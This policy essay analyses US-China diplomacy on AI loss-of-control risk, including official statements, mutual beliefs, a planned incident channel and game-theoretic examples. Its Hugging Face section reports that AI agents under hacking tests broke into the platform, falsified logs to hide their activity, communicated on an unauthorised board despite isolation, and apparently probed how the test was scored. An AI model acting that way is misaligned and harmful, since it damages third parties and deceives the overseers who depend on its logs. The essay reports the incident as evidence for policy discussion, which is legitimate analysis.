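In public, Xi now sounds more worried than Trump. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, quotes a speech in which Xi said AI must be "always under human control". He repeated the point to Trump in Shenzhen. At the summit there, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. He also opposed anything that would control or stifle it, and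 said the next day that "whoever wins SI [super intelligence] wins".

After meeting the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, on 20 September, Bessent said he wanted the two governments to agree on the main risks, and he named runaway AI agents as one of them (Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). His statement is more specific than Trump's remark, and so is better evidence that Washington counts loss of control among the dangers. In May, the worry the two governments shared was misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

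Less than two weeks before that meeting, Bessent had said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was predicting what China would do without saying what it feared. Beijing might keep going because it doesn't see the danger, because it expects the Americans to keep going, or because it thinks the benefits are worth the risk. Learning that Washington was willing to stop would change Beijing's mind only in the second case.

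Taken literally, Bessent's statement describes a coordination game in which he puts the chance of Chinese restraint near zero. The Center for American Progress points out that Chinese cooperation could therefore change the American position on an optimistic reading, but that nothing would on a pessimistic one. Trump's remark about winning fits the pessimistic reading because it suggests that the gain from racing exceeds the danger. A Chinese official who heard both men would have trouble telling which game the Americans thought they were playing.

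Americans don't agree about China either. Most of the insiders in the Los Angeles Times article think China is concentrating on practical uses of AI, such as manufacturing and robots, and isn't trying to reach artificial general intelligence first. If so, it has less to pause than Bessent implied. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says many people in the American AI community can't believe this, and wonder about a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing is as uninterested in artificial general intelligence, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claims.

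Shortly before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post expressing doubts about the Americans. According to the Center for American Progress, many people read it as a list of Beijing's conditions. CCTV asked the United States to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and to prove first that any rules would work equally well against American companies. The post implies that Washington may be presenting a commercial rivalry as a danger to everyone.

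| Order of belief | Evidence about Washington | Evidence about Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| First: do we see the danger? | Bessent names runaway agents as a main risk | Xi says AI must stay under human control, though delegates called the danger academic in 2024 |
| Second: do they see it? | Sullivan thought Beijing found it abstract, while Remler suspects Beijing of hiding what it knows | CCTV's post suggests doubt about American motives |
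| Third: do they believe that we see it? | Sullivan says Beijing takes American proposals for traps | Very little |

The evidence also gets older further down the table. Sullivan left office in January 2025, and what he learned about Chinese suspicion may not have reached Bessent or may no longer be true. Beijing has a similar problem in deciding whether Bessent, Trump or a former official is the best guide to American thinking.

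### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published reports on 26 August. METR found that the agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from each other. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

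Officials in both capitals could read these reports and be sure their counterparts could too. Few events in AI have come closer to being common knowledge between the two governments. Helen Toner, who directs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, called the attack "by far the most visceral evidence" of what losing control could look like.

Bessent instead told CNBC that OpenAI's management was responsible, "not a group of agents" in Now Finance's Chinese account, and that the laboratories could slow their research whenever they wanted. On this reading, the attack resulted from one company's carelessness, which Washington could address without talking to Beijing. His claim that the laboratories could slow down is hard to reconcile with his statement two weeks earlier that "we can't pause".

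Beijing's reading is harder to establish. Xi called for shared rules on AI in Shanghai on 17 July, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He wasn't responding to OpenAI's discovery that its agents were behind the attack, which came three days later. The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese Communist Party probably believes that its own laboratories are under control and that an uncontrollable AI would come from an American company rushing to release a model. This is an American think tank's inference, though CCTV's demand that Washington investigate its own companies is consistent with it.

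If the inference is right, the attack could have alarmed both governments without making either more willing to hold back. Beijing would want American companies to slow down but see little reason to slow its own. The Straits Times reports that Bessent calls Chinese models "dangerous" and says keeping the American lead is the best defence against them. If each government trusts its own AI more than the other's, growing fear may lead both to race harder.

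The Center for American Progress suggested that the American delegation open the September talks with a technical briefing on the attack and then take questions. Besides repeating what is in the published reports, the briefing could show the Chinese delegates which parts of the attack American officials took seriously, and the Americans could learn from the questions which parts worried the Chinese.

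### Several meanings of "loss of control"

The two governments can also use the same words for different fears. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that the Chinese have many definitions of "loss of control", according to the Center for American Progress. An official might use the phrase for an AI system that evades its operators, a powerful model in criminals' hands, or a technology spreading faster than the state can regulate it. When Xi calls for human control, he may have any of these in mind.

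Americans also use the term "loss of control" loosely. The Center for American Progress defines it as a failure to align or control AI models, but then says one possible result is that individuals could make biological weapons more easily. Many researchers would call that misuse, because the AI would be doing what its user wanted.

A government's actions depend on what it means by losing control of AI. Suppose North and South both declare that losing control would be a disaster. North means AI that evades its operators, and it rates the danger of a race at 4. South means AI in the hands of criminals, which it thinks it can prevent by guarding its models, so it rates the danger at only 1. South can act on its declaration by improving its security while racing as fast as before. North will probably conclude that South was lying.

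A shared vocabulary would reduce such mistakes, and experts from Brookings and Tsinghua saw the need for a glossary. Descriptions of events may be easier to agree on than general terms. Officials who dispute what "loss of control" means could still agree that an AI agent copying itself onto a computer outside its developer's network is worrying. The Center for American Progress similarly proposes that the two sides start with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" and widen it later, but admits that a government that doesn't want an agreement can always find fault with a definition.

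### The dialogue and the incident channel

After the May summit, China announced a dialogue on AI, but Washington had made no similar statement when CSIS, an American think tank, published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. By September both governments were describing the talks in public. He Lifeng and Bessent led the first round, where the two sides agreed to set up a channel for serious AI incidents and to meet again by the end of the year. On 21 November, Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two governments had set the next round for the 27th.

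Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen eight days before that date. China's foreign ministry said Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it described no safety mechanism, EconoTimes reports. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working yet (VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026)), but he did say that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

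China's commerce ministry said the September round was part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This helps because the officials in charge have their leaders' attention. But they also bargain over tariffs and farm purchases, so each side has more reason to suspect the other of exaggerating or hiding its fears to get something in return. Chinese negotiators could easily turn the conversation to export controls, as they did in Geneva.

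The two governments still have to decide what the channel is for. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds for using it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. The attack on Hugging Face would have qualified. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack might not have met that threshold.

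Triolo adds that each government would first need to make its companies report serious incidents. Otherwise it might have nothing to pass on. OpenAI took about a week after the attack to identify its own agents, and a government that relied on voluntary disclosure could wait much longer. Triolo also thinks the channel would need technical staff. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, both leaders should be told quickly.

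The side that receives a call might also not believe it. Cyberattacks are already a source of tension, and Trump said after the May summit that when he raised the subject, Xi talked about American attacks. Suppose North finds one of South's AI agents in a hospital network and thinks there is a 30% chance that it got there by accident. South calls to say it was an accident. If South would make that call after 90% of real accidents and 40% of deliberate attacks, North's estimate rises to 49%. If South also hands over logs, and it could supply genuine ones after 90% of accidents but fake them after only 5% of attacks, the estimate rises to 95%. The channel will be much more useful if the two sides agree in advance on which records they will share, though Triolo warns that the channel won't last unless they can protect sensitive information.

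Sisson didn't expect a breakthrough in the second round, and Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown, told VOA that the most realistic goal was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Such a conversation would fill some of the gaps in the table above, since each delegation could ask how the other had interpreted its government's statements.

### Measuring what each side thinks the other believes

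Researchers measure second-order beliefs by asking people what they think and what they think others think, then comparing the answers to see how wrong the guesses are. In a 1972 survey, white Americans greatly overestimated their neighbours' support for segregation. American and Chinese officials have far less contact with each other than neighbours do, so their guesses about each other could easily be as bad.

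The same method could work for AI. Each country's officials would say whether they thought losing control was a serious danger, then estimate what share of their foreign counterparts thought so. Suppose 60% of South's officials are worried, but North's officials guess 30%. For simplicity, let these shares stand for the chance that South's government is worried, and suppose that a worried South would show restraint. At a danger cost of 4, North needs 50% confidence that South will show restraint before doing the same, so its wrong guess leads it to race. Publishing the true figure would make restraint worthwhile for North.

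Serving officials probably wouldn't answer such a survey honestly, even if their governments let them answer. Participants in the unofficial talks might answer honestly if the survey were anonymous, and the organisers could publish the averages for both countries at the same time. But these participants chose to discuss AI risk with foreigners, so they probably worry about it more than their colleagues do and understand the other side better. Their answers might be most useful for revealing mistakes that even well-informed people make.

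### Is the fear a bargaining move?

In the restraint game, a country that races gains 2 if its rival holds back, so it has a motive to exaggerate the danger. Washington has some reason to suspect that Xi talks about human control because China is behind and wants the Americans to slow down. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind in order to win concessions, and cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration. American officials later came to think that those agreements had put American companies at a disadvantage.

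The Geneva talks don't fit this account very well. A government that wanted to scare its rival into slowing down would have agreed that runaway AI was terrifying, but the Chinese delegates seemed indifferent. They might have feigned indifference as a different bargaining tactic, to get the Americans to loosen export controls in exchange for cooperation. But a theory that explains both alarm and indifference as tactics is hard to disprove, and Xi's statements about AI can't show whether it is true.

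A government's sacrifices are better evidence of its fear than its speeches are. Suppose North thinks there is a 40% chance that South is truly afraid of losing control of AI. South would give a speech calling for human control 95% of the time if it were afraid and 80% of the time if it were only bargaining, so a speech would raise North's estimate to just 44%. If South instead restricted its own companies, which it would do 50% of the time if afraid and 10% of the time if only bargaining, the estimate would rise to 77%.

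By this test, Washington has already given some evidence that it fears losing control of AI. The Center for American Progress reports that Washington used export controls to take two of Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of another model. It did not place the same restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. A government that cared only about staying ahead would probably not restrict its own companies more than its rival's. But Washington may have acted out of fear of hackers or foreign spies, which makes these measures weaker evidence that it fears losing control.

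Much of this evidence is also hard for Beijing to see because the Trump administration has kept its framework for reviewing models secret. CCTV asked for proof that rules would bind American companies, although according to the Center for American Progress, the rules already bound them more tightly than Chinese companies. Beijing could check this if the administration published the framework.

China could offer comparable evidence by holding back a powerful open-weight model that it judged unsafe. Some experts think Xi hinted at such restrictions in his speech. They would set back China's effort to spread its AI abroad, which relies heavily on free models. To show that it feared losing control of AI and not just misuse, Beijing would also have to restrict models that its companies use only internally, where outsiders could not reach them.
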